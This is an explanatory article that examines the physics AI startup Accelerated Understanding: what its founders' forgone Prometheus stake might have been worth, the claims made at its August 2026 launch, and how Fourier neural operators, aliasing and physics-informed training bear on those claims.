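| 35% before the Series B; $41 billion excludes $12 billion of new money | 27.1% | $14.35 billion |
| 35% before the Series B; $41 billion includes $8.3 billion of new money | 27.9% | $11.4 billion |
| 35% before the Series B; $41 billion includes $12 billion of new money | 24.8% | $10.15 billion |
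| 35% before a Series A that sold 20%; $41 billion includes $12 billion of new money | 19.8% | $8.12 billion |

Even these sums are values on paper. On the usual vesting schedule, the couple would have owned only three-eighths of their shares outright after 18 months, worth about $3.8 billion in the $10.15 billion case. They could not easily have sold those shares either, since Prometheus is a private company and Bezos told CNBC that it was too early to think about a public listing. Investors in start-ups also usually have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If Prometheus's investors have that right and someone bought the company for $14.5 billion, the amount that Bezos says it has raised, the investors could take all of it, leaving the couple's 24.8% worth nothing.

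The larger problem is that Anandkumar and Jenik were offered 35% of the company described in the letter, not of Prometheus as it exists now. Prometheus has raised nine times the $2 billion in the letter if its rounds are added up, or a little over seven times by Bezos's count. Bezos's decision to become a chief executive may have helped considerably in raising the larger rounds. He might have made the same decision with Anandkumar in charge of the science, or he might have stayed an investor. Her approach could have produced better or worse results than Prometheus has.

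The couple could only have judged the plan as it stood at the time. If investors had put in the whole $2 billion at once for 40% of the company, it would have been worth $5 billion, and the couple's 35% would have shrunk to 21%, or $1.05 billion. That is about a tenth of what the June 2026 valuation suggests.

The stake the founders kept in Accelerated Understanding is just as hard to value, because nobody outside the company knows how much of it they own or what an investor would pay for it. If they own 80%, the company would have to be worth about $12.7 billion for their shares to match the $10.15 billion.

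## The August 2026 launch and the model's tests

Accelerated Understanding launched publicly on 25 August 2026, after about two and a half years of work. Anandkumar and Jenik presented a physics foundation model, which is trained on many physical systems and meant to work across all of them. It uses neural operators instead of a Transformer. Dastin reported that it handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single query during tests. Its predictions include changes that nobody can see, such as heat spreading inside a chip.

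The plan dates back to at least February 2024, when Anandkumar (2024) proposed a foundation model for science and engineering in slides for the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the US government. Researchers would first train the model on several datasets about partial differential equations, including long, detailed simulations in three dimensions. They would then fine-tune it by training it a little further on data from one task.

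At the launch she promised customers one AI that could handle any physics question a business might have, instead of a fragile, custom-made mathematical model for each. Dastin does not say whether customers still need the fine-tuning. If they do, a chip maker and a weather service would have different versions of the model, though each should cost much less than a new model.

The other published figures come from the interview both founders gave Latent Space after the launch. According to Summify's automated summary, they said they had trained models with up to 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns) and used up to 1 trillion data points at a time in training. The summary's wording may be inaccurate in places, but its figure for the largest query matches Dastin's. All these numbers come from the founders, and no known technical paper describes the tests.

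### What 5 trillion data points could look like

The founders have not said what the largest query contained, but an invented example shows how a physical problem can reach that size. A grid over a cubic metre of air around a hot machine part, with 1,000 points along each side, has a billion points, a millimetre apart. Recording the pressure, the temperature and the speed of the air in each of three directions at every point takes 5 billion numbers for one moment. It takes 5 trillion for 1,000 moments, which cover one second if they are a millisecond apart.

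The total falls quickly on a coarser grid because it depends on four dimensions at once. The table uses the same five quantities and two bytes per number, a common format in AI.

| Points along each direction | Moments in time | Numbers in total | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 500 million | 1 gigabyte |
| 300 | 300 | 40.5 billion | 81 gigabytes |
| 670 | 670 | about 1 trillion | 2 terabytes |
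| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 trillion | 10 terabytes |

The company would need at least 50 AI chips, each with 200 gigabytes of memory, to hold the largest example. It would probably need many more, because a neural network turns the few numbers at each point into a longer list while it works. With 64 numbers per point, the data would fill 128 terabytes, or 640 chips, not counting the memory needed for the model itself.

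The chips also can't work independently, which is part of why it takes serious engineering just to run a network at this scale. If each chip holds a small block of the air, it needs data on what is about to flow in from the neighboring blocks. The chips therefore have to keep exchanging data and can lose a lot of time waiting for it.

A single query like the one in the example would be unusually large, at two-thirds the size of the Well, a physics data set that the research group Polymathic AI compiled and used for its foundation model, Walrus. According to *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words*, a 2025 article from the Simons Foundation, the Well takes up 15 terabytes and covers 19 scenarios, including merging neutron stars and sound waves.

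It is also unclear what the company counts as a piece of data. If it counts grid points and each point carries five quantities, its largest query involved 25 trillion numbers. The founders have not said how much of the 5 trillion was input and how much was output. In the example, a user might supply only the first moment, 5 billion numbers, and the model would produce the other 999 moments.

A numerical solver could work on the same cubic metre of air without holding 5 trillion numbers in memory at once. It keeps the present moment in memory, computes the next one and saves the old one to disk if needed. Even at eight bytes per number, the more precise format that solvers normally use, one moment takes up 40 gigabytes, which fits on a single large chip. The model's context is so long partly because it treats all the moments together. That could still be worth doing if it avoids the solver's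 long series of steps. But the 5 trillion figure is only evidence that the model can process a very large query, not that its answer is right.

### The comparison with language models

Dastin writes that 5 trillion data points is about 5 million times what the flagship language models of Anthropic and Google can typically take in, and compares it to reading *War and Peace* 5 million times in one sitting. The arithmetic is correct, but it divides data points by tokens, which are different units.

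The number of data points depends on how finely someone chooses to divide the space. In a room where the air is 20 degrees everywhere, a grid with ten points along each direction holds 1,000 temperatures, and a grid with 1,000 points along each direction holds a billion. The second grid has a million times as many data points but no more information. The Tolstoy comparison is better than it looks in this respect, because rereading *War and Peace* also adds no new text.

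Real problems are rarely so uniform. Turbulent air has small eddies inside large ones, and a chip has features far smaller than the chip itself, so a fine grid can be essential. Summify says the company's model takes in this data raw, whereas video models often average pixels or group them into patches. Averaging can be dangerous in engineering because it can hide small extremes. If a program averages blocks of eight by eight by eight points, a hot spot one point wide and 40 degrees warmer than its surroundings raises its block's average by less than a tenth of a degree. A Transformer that groups points into patches can learn to keep some of that information, but it has to fit 512 points into one token.

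Patches also allow a somewhat fairer comparison. If a Transformer merged eight points along each direction and eight moments in time into each token, the example with 5 trillion numbers would come to about 244 million tokens. That is still 244 times what a flagship language model can take, but far less than 5 million times.

### Larger queries than in training

The largest query had five times as much data as the largest training sample. This is expected because training takes more memory than answering a query. To adjust the parameters during training, the program has to keep the intermediate results from every layer of the network or compute them again later. When it answers a query, it can discard them as it goes.

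With four dimensions, five times as many points means only about 50% more along each (1,000 instead of 670 in the table). If the company used the extra points for finer detail, neural operators are a sensible choice, since they are designed to work at more than one resolution. Caltech describes tests on two standard fluid problems in which they kept their accuracy at resolutions that were not used in training. Industrial problems may be harder, because a finer grid can reveal small eddies that were invisible on the coarser one. The company could also have used the extra points to cover a larger space or a longer time. Predicting further ahead is a different test, because small early errors can grow.

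According to Summify, the founders said "up to" 1 trillion parameters, so they have presumably trained several sizes of the model. Nobody has reported which size customers will use. The size that handled the 5 trillion data points is also unreported, and it may not have been the largest.

That combination could be very expensive. For each token, a basic language model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. If a physics model with a trillion parameters did the same for each of the example's trillion combinations of grid point and moment, a single query would take 2 trillion trillion operations. A chip that does a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 560,000 hours, which would cost about $1.1 million at $2 an hour. The true cost is probably far lower, because the company may have used a smaller model and a neural operator can apply many of its parameters to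 patterns across the whole grid instead of to each point separately.

Most customers won't need queries this large. Summify reports that the company reserves the full 5 trillion for the most complex problems, and that lower resolutions are enough for early design work. An engineer comparing 200 ways to cool a chip could start at about the resolution in the first row of the table, which has a ten-thousandth of the data, and run only the best few designs at full resolution.

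### One model for several kinds of physics

According to Summify, the founders claim that one model trained on several areas of physics performed better than equally large models trained on one area each. They deliberately chose areas that look different, including semiconductors, energy and aerospace. The company needs this result to hold up because a chip maker would have little reason to want a model also trained on aircraft if one trained only on chips worked just as well for chips.

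The result is plausible because very different physical processes can share the same mathematics. The equation for heat moving along a spoon also describes, in simple cases, how atoms of an added element spread through silicon during chip manufacturing. With pressure in place of temperature, it describes how a pressure change spreads through the wet rock around a geothermal well, so a network that has learned one of these processes has learned much of the other two.

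The founders' explanation is broader. Summify lists energy conservation, causality and object permanence (the principle that things still exist when out of sight) as lessons that carry over from one area to another. Object permanence seems more useful to a robot than to a model of heat flow. Some areas also have little in common. Supersonic air forms shock waves, where pressure jumps almost instantly, while heat spreading through metal smooths out sharp differences in temperature. Training on both could help with each, or the two could compete for the same parameters.

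The founders have published no numbers for this comparison. The summary calls the combined model "larger" and the separate ones "equally large", so their actual sizes are uncertain, and the significance of the result depends on them. For example, if three separate models had 100 billion parameters each, a combined model with 100 billion would have done all three jobs better with a third of the total parameters, while one with 300 billion would have had as many parameters as the three together.

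The amount of training data could also explain the result. If, for example, each separate model learned from 10,000 simulations in its own area and the combined model learned from all 30,000, the combined model may have performed better simply because it had more data. Combining the data would still be useful where data is scarce, and Latent Space notes that open data sets in many of these fields have only tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. But a chip maker that can afford 30,000 chip simulations would want to know whether a model trained on those would do better.

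An average could also hide areas where the combined model is worse. If the separate models had errors of 2%, 4% and 12% in their three areas, their average error would be 6%. A combined model with errors of 3%, 5% and 7% would average 5% but be worse in two of the three areas, where customers should prefer the separate models.

A harder test would use a kind of physics missing from the training data. The Simons Foundation says Walrus can apply physics it has seen in one case to a new one, but Walrus deals only with fluids and fluid-like systems. Accelerated Understanding claims benefits across a much wider range, so a table of the model's errors in each area, with and without training on the others, would be more informative than another record for context length.

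### The missing measurements

The most basic gap in the published figures is that none of them measures how far the model's predictions are from those of a good numerical solver on problems it was not trained on. Many customers would need more than an average error. A model that is wrong by one degree on average but by 15 degrees at the hottest point of a chip would be no use to someone trying to stop that point from overheating. Because solvers are also approximate, the company would need to compare some predictions with laboratory measurements too.

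The model's speed is also unknown. Anandkumar's 2024 slides list a speed-up of about 100,000 times for neural operators, alongside examples from fusion and ultrasound, but those results predate the new model, which may be far larger and slower.

Any speed-up also depends on how fine a grid the solver used. In the simple scheme for a solid block described earlier, halving the distance between points multiplies the work by 32, so a grid four times coarser needs about a thousandth of the work. If the coarse grid would have been accurate enough for the customer, a neural network 1,000 times faster than the solver on the fine grid saves no time over the solver on the coarse one. A fair test measures how long each method takes to reach the same accuracy.

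Speed comparisons usually leave out the cost of making the model. If a company spends $2 million on training data and training, and each query costs $1 where a solver run costs $100, the model becomes the cheaper option after about 20,200 queries. One engineering team might take years to run that many, while 50 teams would need about 400 each. This is a good commercial argument for a single model that many industries share. Training a trillion-parameter model would cost far more than $2 million, so Accelerated Understanding will need a lot of queries, or customers who will pay well for each one.

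### Customers and target markets

The company is selling to businesses first and has no consumer product. At the launch, the founders talked about chip design, robotics, extreme weather and geological data for energy companies. In the later interview, they said they would start with just semiconductors and energy, two industries that already rely heavily on simulation.

Anandkumar told Business Standard that chips heat up more as they get smaller and designers pack more features into a tiny space, and that the challenge is to lay everything out so that "the physics does not come in the way". For example, if a busy circuit warms its own spot by 40 degrees and a spot right beside it by 15, two such circuits side by side would each run 55 degrees above their surroundings. Moving them apart until each warms the other by only 3 degrees would lower that to 43 degrees, but signals would have further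 to travel, which might slow the chip. A real chip involves a vast number of these trade-offs.

Summify also mentions the joint design of digital and analogue circuits. Digital circuits switch between two states, which produces heat and electrical noise. Analogue circuits, such as those in a radio receiver, work with continuous voltages that the noise can disturb. Teams often design the two separately and leave a safety margin between them. A model that could predict how they affect each other might let teams reduce the margin and make a smaller or faster chip.

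For this work the company needs process design kits as well as general physics. A kit is a set of files describing what a chip factory can make and how the resulting parts behave electrically. Factories usually share these kits with customers under strict confidentiality. The kits came up in the founders' interview, so the founders evidently know about the problem, but they have not said which factories, if any, have given them access.

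Anandkumar's claims for the product have become slightly stronger since the launch. In August the company expected less trial and error in the laboratory. In October Business Standard reported her as saying that the model replaces the expensive experiments needed to find out whether an idea works. Her example supports a more limited claim, since her team designed a better medical catheter by simulating many shapes but still had to print the chosen one and test it.

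She also told the newspaper that the model "provides directional feedback" on how to improve an idea. A neural network makes this fairly easy, because a program can calculate how each small change to the input would alter the output. If a circuit layout is too hot, for example, an engineer can learn that moving a circuit slightly to the left would cool it. Some numerical solvers can do the same, but they usually take more work to program.

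This kind of search makes accuracy even more important. A program looking for the coolest layout will try thousands, and if the model wrongly predicts that one stays cold, the program is likely to choose it. Engineers would need to check the chosen layout with a solver, and preferably on a real chip.

Energy work includes both designing equipment, which resembles the chip work, and exploring for resources such as geothermal heat or minerals that industry needs. In exploration, the company would have to use measurements at the surface and in a few boreholes to infer what rock lies between them. Many arrangements of rock can produce the same measurements, so even a perfect understanding of the physics would not always give a single answer. A useful model would show an energy company the range of possibilities and, ideally, where to drill next to narrow them down.

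There is little evidence of actual customers. In October Anandkumar declined to name the chip makers the company is working with on new kinds of chips, and "working with" could mean a paid contract, a free trial or a research project. Summify mentions a lot of outside interest after the launch, which is encouraging but isn't revenue. A new chip usually takes years to go from first design to sale, so the lack of a finished product by late 2026 doesn't count against the company.

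Most of the successes that the press mentions alongside the company came from earlier models. Business Standard writes of Anandkumar that weather agencies have already embraced "her AI model", which a reader could easily take for the one launched in August. But her slides from February 2024 already list the catheter and a weather model in use at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. These earlier successes are good evidence that she can turn neural operators into something practical for one problem at a time, whereas the new company is selling a single model for all of them.

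## How neural operators work

Accelerated Understanding has not published its model's design, but the mathematics of neural operators is public, and much of it comes from Anandkumar's group. This mathematics explains how one trained network can work on grids of different sizes, and why a finer grid does not always give a better answer.

### Operators

An ordinary function turns one number into another, such as a position along a metal rod into the temperature there. An operator turns one function into another. Differentiation, for example, turns sin x into cos x. Engineers mostly want the operator that solves a partial differential equation, such as the one that turns the temperature at each point on the rod now into the temperature at each point a minute later. A neural operator learns from examples to approximate such an operator.

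Most neural networks turn one fixed-length list of numbers into another. NVIDIA's *AI-Aided Engineering* describes neural operators as learning maps between functions and physical fields, rather than between "fixed finite-dimensional vectors". In practice a neural operator also receives a list, because a computer can't store a value for every point of a continuous function. But its learned weights are not tied to particular grid points, so the list can have 64 entries or 64,000.

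The basic step in many neural operators is a weighted sum over the whole region:

(Kv)(x) = ∫ κ(x, y) v(y) dy

To find the new value at position x, the network multiplies the old value v(y) at every position y by a weight κ(x, y) and adds up the results. It learns κ during training. Calculating this directly takes about as much computation as attention, because a grid of n points has n² pairs. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) greatly reduced the computation by making the weight depend only on the difference x − y. This is the seven-author paper mentioned earlier, which appeared at a conference in 2021.

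With that restriction, the sum is a convolution. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves, turns a convolution into a simple multiplication for each wave. The restriction also means that a point affects its neighbour in the same way everywhere. This suits a block of pure copper, but in a chip, where copper runs through silicon, the network needs a map of the materials as an extra input and has to learn the differences in other ways.

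### One Fourier layer

A Fourier neural operator is a stack of layers that all have the same form:

v′(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹(R · F v)(x) )

The symbols are:

- v is the function entering the layer. At each position x it holds d numbers, called channels, which the network makes from quantities such as temperature and pressure.
- F is the Fourier transform. For each frequency k, it gives the height and position of that wave in every channel.
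- R is a set of learned weights, with one d × d matrix of complex numbers for each frequency the layer keeps. It can strengthen, weaken or shift a wave and mix the channels. The layer sets all waves above a chosen cutoff to zero.
- F⁻¹ is the inverse transform, which adds the waves back together into a function of position.
- W is another learned d × d matrix. The layer applies it to the channels at each point separately, using the same W everywhere.
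- σ is the nonlinearity, a simple fixed function that acts on each number alone. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero.
- v′ is the function that goes on to the next layer.

A small network before the first layer turns the raw quantities into d channels, and another after the last layer turns the channels into the answer. Li and colleagues used four layers with a cutoff of 12 frequencies in each direction, which they found sufficient for all their test problems.

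The Fourier part carries influence across the whole region in a single layer, because every wave covers every position. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) lists this as one of the main reasons to work with frequencies. W preserves some of the fine detail above the cutoff, and σ lets waves affect one another. Without σ, the whole stack would be equivalent to one linear operation, in which doubling the input always doubles the output, as it does in simple heat flow but not in turbulent air.

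### Heat on a ring

Take a thin metal ring of circumference 2π, so that x = 0 and x = 2π are the same point. Let the diffusivity α in the heat equation be 0.1, and ask what happens to the temperature in one unit of time. The second derivative of sin kx is −k² sin kx, so a wave of frequency k keeps its shape and shrinks at a rate of 0.1k². After one unit of time its height is exp(−0.1k²) times what it was. This factor is 0.905 for frequency 1 and 0.407 for frequency 3, so

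sin x + 0.5 sin 3x becomes 0.905 sin x + 0.203 sin 3x.

The broad wave loses less than 10% of its height, while the narrow one loses nearly 60%. At x = π/2 the temperature rises from 0.5 to 0.702, because the narrow wave had made a dip there and heat flows into it from both sides.

A Fourier layer can do this calculation exactly with only one channel, if R(k) = exp(−0.1k²), W = 0 and σ leaves its input unchanged.

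The layer stores one multiplier per frequency and no values for individual grid points. On grids of both 8 and 800 points around the ring, the Fourier transform gives a wave of height 1 at frequency 1 and a wave of height 0.5 at frequency 3, so the layer applies the same two multipliers. At x = π/2, a point on both grids, the layer's output is 0.702 in each case. The simple numerical solver described earlier would need more than 3,200 time steps on the 800-point ring.

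This problem does not require a neural network, since Joseph Fourier solved it with the same waves two centuries ago. A network is useful when nobody can write down the multipliers and it has to learn them from examples. From the example above, it could find the multipliers for frequencies 1 and 3 by division, but it would learn nothing about frequency 2, which the example does not contain.

### Aliasing

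The nonlinearity makes grids more troublesome. Suppose σ squares its input, which is easier to follow than the functions that real networks use. Squaring sin 3x gives

sin² 3x = ½ − ½ cos 6x,

which contains a wave of twice the original frequency. Eight points are too few to show it:

| x | 0 | π/4 | π/2 | 3π/4 | π | 5π/4 | 3π/2 | 7π/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos 6x | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
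| cos 2x | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two waves differ between the grid points: at x = π/8, cos 6x is −0.71 and cos 2x is +0.71. But a program that has only the eight grid values can't distinguish them, and the Fourier transform will show a wave of frequency 2. Engineers call this aliasing. A grid of N points can represent frequencies only up to N/2, the Nyquist limit. *Towards Stability of Autoregressive Neural Operators* (2023) gives the general rule that a frequency k looks the same on the grid as k plus any multiple of N. Here −2 + 8 = 6, so frequency 6 looks the same as frequency −2, and a cosine wave of frequency −2 is identical to one of frequency 2.

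Aliasing can make a network's answer worse on a finer grid. Suppose a toy network squares its input and then applies a Fourier step with a cutoff of 3, without the W term, and is trained on a grid of eight points to return the square of sin 3x. Squaring creates a wave of frequency 6, which appears at frequency 2 on this grid. The network learns to leave frequency 2 unchanged, and its answer is right at all eight points. On 16 points, the wave appears at its true frequency of 6, which is above the cutoff, so the network deletes it and returns 0.5 everywhere. At x = 0 the correct answer is 0, which the network returned on the coarse grid.

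In *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025) describe much the same problem in real networks, which learn to work on aliased signals when trained with too many frequencies. On a finer grid the aliasing disappears, but the network still applies the weights it learned for those signals. The authors strongly recommend keeping less than half of the frequencies the training grid can represent, so that squaring a signal doesn't take it past the Nyquist limit. A designer can also apply σ on a temporarily finer grid and then filter out the highest frequencies.

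Conventional solvers face this problem too. *Spectral Informed Neural Network* (2024) describes the "2/3 rule", under which a program discards the top third of the frequencies, so that when it multiplies two of the remaining waves, any aliasing falls among the discarded frequencies. *Representation Equivalent Neural Operators* (2023) defines a class of networks with no aliasing error at all, for which working on the samples is equivalent to working on the continuous function.

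Removing aliasing makes the answers on different grids agree, but it can't supply missing detail. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested one network designed to avoid aliasing. It did so, but could not predict frequencies higher than those in its training data. "Zero-shot super-resolution" means running a network on a finer grid than it was trained on, without further training.

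Aliasing does more harm in some problems than in others. In *Spectral Neural Operators* (2022), aliasing roughly doubled the error when a network learned integration, which smooths a function, and increased the error fivefold when it learned differentiation, which amplifies fine detail. Heat spreading through a chip should therefore be easier to model than a shock wave in supersonic air.

There is also a limit that has nothing to do with aliasing. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, proved that good results on the training grid cannot guarantee good results on a finer one, even for very simple linear operators and perfectly known inputs. They constructed a family of operators whose outputs can agree at every point of the training grid and differ in between. No amount of data from that grid can show which operator is the right one. If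 the finer grid has m times as many points, then for some operator in the family the average squared error is at least

(a²/4)(1 − 1/m),

where a is the smallest size that the input function takes anywhere. With a = 1 and a grid twice as fine, this is 0.125, which is large for outputs of around 1.

The proof depends on outputs that can jump freely between grid points. Subedi and Tewari also showed that a finer grid is safe if the outputs of both the true operator and the network are smooth enough, meaning that the difference between values at two nearby points stays within a set limit that shrinks as the points get closer. Solutions of many equations like the heat equation meet this condition, but a shock wave may not.

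Summify lists "resolution invariance" among the model's strengths. Subedi and Tewari define a similar term, "discretization invariance", to mean that the network's output approaches a limit as the input grid becomes finer. A network can have this property and still be inaccurate, because the limit itself can be wrong.

### The approximation theorem

Supporters of neural operators often mention that they are "universal". For the Fourier type, Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mishra (2021), in *On universal approximation and error bounds for Fourier Neural Operators*, proved the following. Let G be a continuous operator and K a compact set of input functions. For any error ε greater than zero, there is a Fourier neural operator N such that

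‖G(a) − N(a)‖ ≤ ε for every a in K.

The double bars denote the size of the difference between two functions. "Continuous" means that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. A compact set is, loosely, one whose functions are limited in both size and roughness. For a chip, K could contain all heating patterns up to a certain power and sharpness. The theorem does not cover patterns outside K.

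The result is strong because ε can be any positive number, however small, and the bound holds for every input in K, not only on average. But it guarantees only that an accurate enough network exists. It does not show how large the network must be, how many training examples it needs or whether training will find the right weights.

Kovachki and colleagues partly answered the question of how large the network must be. In the worst case, it may have to grow exponentially as the error, ε, shrinks. If its size doubled each time 1/ε rose by one, reducing the error from 10% to 5% would make it about a thousand times larger. Under suitable assumptions, they proved a much better bound for two important equations, one for slow flow through porous material such as rock and the other for ordinary fluids. For these equations, halving the error requires a network little more than twice as large.

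Less is known about the data a neural operator needs. *Controlling Statistical, Discretization, and Truncation Errors in Learning Fourier Linear Operators* (2024) bounds the errors caused by too few examples, too coarse a grid and too few frequencies. The bounds apply only to the linear Fourier step, and the paper leaves even a single layer with a nonlinearity to future work.

The theorem also does little to support the case for one model of all physics. It might apply to many equations at once if they were treated as a single operator, with the choice of equation as part of the input, but it would still give no reason to expect the combined network to be smaller or more accurate than separate ones. DeepONets, an older kind of operator network, have a similar theorem, so universality is not special to this design.

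### The cost of a trillion points

The fast Fourier transform needs about 4 × 10¹³ basic steps for each channel, compared with the trillion trillion (10²⁴) comparisons per layer that full attention needs. The algorithm splits a list of numbers into its even-numbered and odd-numbered entries, then splits each half in the same way until single numbers remain. A trillion numbers take about 40 rounds of splitting, and recombining the pieces takes about a trillion steps per round.

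A full layer does more than this, but the gap remains enormous. Suppose each point has 64 channels and a chip does a thousand trillion operations a second. At full speed, one chip with enough memory would compute a Fourier layer in about half a minute, while a million such chips would need about three days for one layer of full attention. Anandkumar told Latent Space that all the world's computing would not be enough. By this estimate, that is an exaggeration for a single query, but it is fair for training, which would require a huge number of these calculations.

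But this count understates how long the Fourier transform takes. Every wave depends on every point, so the chips have to exchange nearly all their data. If the 640 chips in the earlier example each sent 200 gigabytes at 50 gigabytes a second, one exchange would take four seconds, while the transform's arithmetic should take well under a second. At this scale, the speed of the connections between chips may matter more than the number of operations.

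A Transformer that merges points into patches, as in the earlier example with 244 million tokens, has only about 6 × 10¹⁶ pairs to compare. With 1,000 numbers per token, a thousand chips could compute one layer of attention in about four minutes. That is still a lot of computation, but it is clearly possible, so Anandkumar is wrong if she means that no Transformer can work at this scale.

Each of those patches covers 4,096 points in space and time, with five physical quantities at each point, so the network has to compress 20,480 numbers into 1,000. This compression may work well for smooth air, where neighbouring values are similar, but badly for a thin crack or a shock wave.

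The network can also compare each point only with those nearby. With a window that reaches four points in every direction, it would make about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ comparisons per layer. Influence would spread four points per layer, so it would take 250 layers to cross a grid 1,000 points wide. Another form of attention reduces computation by condensing the whole grid into a fixed-size summary that every point can use. Distant points can still influence each other, but it is harder for the network to pick out any one of them.

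Fourier layers also save computation by ignoring fine detail. With a cutoff of 12 on a grid 1,000 points wide, the shortest wave they keep is about 83 points long. W and σ can preserve or recreate finer features, but they work on each point separately and pass no information between points. Duruisseaux and colleagues devote a section of their guide to adding local calculations that combine information from neighboring points.

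Both designs can reach a trillion points, but transformers do so by merging points, which loses detail inside each patch, while Fourier layers represent long-range effects only coarsely and treat every location alike. Fourier layers can process the raw data, and the computation required grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Which loss matters more depends on the problem and can't be determined from operation counts.

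The fast Fourier transform also requires evenly spaced points. Conventional solvers often put more points where there is more detail and fewer elsewhere. On an even grid with a spacing of 10 nanometres, a single flat layer of a chip one centimetre square has a trillion points. Researchers have developed neural operators for irregular shapes, and some of these operators first transfer the data to an even grid.

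### Training on the equations

A network can learn from a partial differential equation directly, without a solver's answer for every example. For the ring, a training program takes the network's prediction u and calculates

r(x, t) = ∂u/∂t − 0.1 ∂²u/∂x².

Researchers call r the residual. It is zero wherever the prediction obeys the heat equation. The program adjusts the weights to make the average of r² small, usually together with the ordinary error on examples. In the version that Sakarvadia and colleagues tested, the total is

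L = (1 − w) L_data + w L_phys,

where L_data is the error on the examples, L_phys is the error in obeying the equation, and w sets the balance between them.

Suppose the network predicts exp(−0.2t) sin x, a wave that shrinks twice as fast as it should. Its residual is −0.1 exp(−0.2t) sin x. At x = π/2 and t = 0, the residual is −0.1, because the predicted temperature there falls at a rate of 0.2 and the equation requires 0.1. The program gets a correction like this for every position and moment.

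According to Summify, the founders use the equations in this way and contrast this dense feedback with the much sparser human ratings that help train language models. They also said that it lets the model become better than its original training data. This is plausible, because simulations on a coarse grid contain errors that the equations do not. Using the equations would also help with new designs, for which no data exists yet.

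Besides the residual, the program has to check that the prediction starts from the right temperatures and behaves correctly at the edges, because a temperature of zero everywhere satisfies the heat equation perfectly.

A small residual doesn't always mean a small error, either. If a steady ripple of 0.01 sin 30x is added to the correct answer, the temperature is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the residual reaches 0.9. With a steady error of sin x instead, the temperature is wrong by as much as 1, but the residual reaches only 0.1. Training would mainly reduce the ripple, even though an engineer might never notice it.

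Edges cause further problems because Fourier methods treat a region as if it joined up with itself, like the ring. Designers add padding around regions that don't, but Duruisseaux and colleagues warn that simple padding can produce false oscillations when a program needs accurate derivatives near the boundary, as it does to compute the residual. They describe better ways to extend the data smoothly. Jumps are also a problem, because the derivatives do not exist at an idealised shock wave.

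The equation may also be wrong for the real object. If the metal's true diffusivity were 0.12, the wave sin x would shrink to 0.887 of its height in one unit of time. A network trained on the equation with a diffusivity of 0.1 would learn 0.905, no matter how many residuals its training included. Summify presents the laws of physics as a way to close the gap between simulation and reality, but they can do so only where the company has the right equations and the right values to put in them.

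The results of Sakarvadia and colleagues are also discouraging. On three standard problems they tried w at 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and training on data alone gave the best results every time. Among the networks that used the equation, those that gave it less weight did better. Some failed to fit even the kind of data they had trained on. Duruisseaux and colleagues blame poor tuning for many negative results about Fourier neural operators, but that explanation is less convincing here because Sakarvadia and colleagues report extensive tuning. A better defence is that a solver can easily produce examples for all three textbook problems, while the founders' argument applies mainly where examples are scarce. This experiment doesn't rule out a benefit there.

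### The company's own design

Few details of the company's design are public apart from its use of neural operators. According to Summify, training moves from simpler equations and lower resolutions to harder equations and higher resolutions. If the company trains on several resolutions throughout, that should reduce the problems with finer grids. Sakarvadia and colleagues got much better results across resolutions by adding a small amount of fine-grid data to a lot of coarse data, which takes less computation to produce.

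The founders have not said which kind of neural operator they use. A Fourier design is a reasonable guess because Anandkumar's weather models use one, adapted to the sphere, but "neural operator" is a broad term. Caltech describes her group's method for turning existing computer vision and language designs into neural operators, and Duruisseaux and colleagues include attention among the calculations that researchers can adapt. The company's model could therefore use some form of attention without being a standard Transformer.

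The founders have also not published the number of layers and channels, the frequency cutoff if there is one, the equations used in training or how the model handles irregular shapes. The reported figure of up to a trillion parameters does little to narrow the possibilities. By Duruisseaux and colleagues' formula, a plain Fourier neural operator with four layers, 128 channels and 12 retained modes in each of four dimensions would have about 1.4 billion weights in its Fourier steps. Increasing only the modes, to 64 per dimension, would raise that to 1.1 trillion.

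## What experiments and practical use have shown

Accelerated Understanding has not yet published error figures for its own model, so the best evidence on its approach comes from other people's experiments. Researchers at Caltech, Nvidia and elsewhere have tested neural operators since 2020, mostly with networks built for a single problem. That is easier than what the company is attempting, so failures in those tests are stronger evidence about its approach than successes, which are encouraging but inconclusive.

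### The first speed-up

In 2020, Li and colleagues' hardest test of the Fourier neural operator was predicting the flow of a two-dimensional fluid in a square whose opposite edges join up. They generated flows with a numerical solver, trained the network on some and measured its errors on others. For a fairly thick fluid, the error was under 1%. At a tenth of that viscosity, the flow became chaotic, and the error rose to 16% with 1,000 training flows and 8% with 10,000. A U-Net, a network design popular for images, had an error of 12% when trained on the same 10,000 flows.

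The network's speed attracted more attention. On a grid of 256 by 256 points, the network took 0.005 seconds and the solver took 2.2 seconds, both on a graphics chip. Li and colleagues then used each to estimate a flow's starting state from a few noisy measurements of its final state, which took 30,000 runs. The network finished in two and a half minutes and the solver in more than 18 hours. Generating the training data and training the network had taken 12 hours, so the network saved time overall only after about 19,700 runs.

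These timings give a speed-up of 440 times. The paper's abstract claims a speed-up of up to a thousand times, and that larger figure became one of the best-known results in the field.

### Weak baselines

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article that used machine learning to solve fluid equations and compared its speed with that of a conventional method. They found 82 articles, 76 of which claimed that machine learning beat the conventional method. They judged 60 of those 76 comparisons unfair, two doubtful and 14 fair.

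By their rules, a fair comparison tests both methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and uses a conventional method that is efficient for the problem. Many articles instead compared a fairly inaccurate network with the very accurate solver that had produced its training data, even though the solver would also have run faster on a coarser grid.

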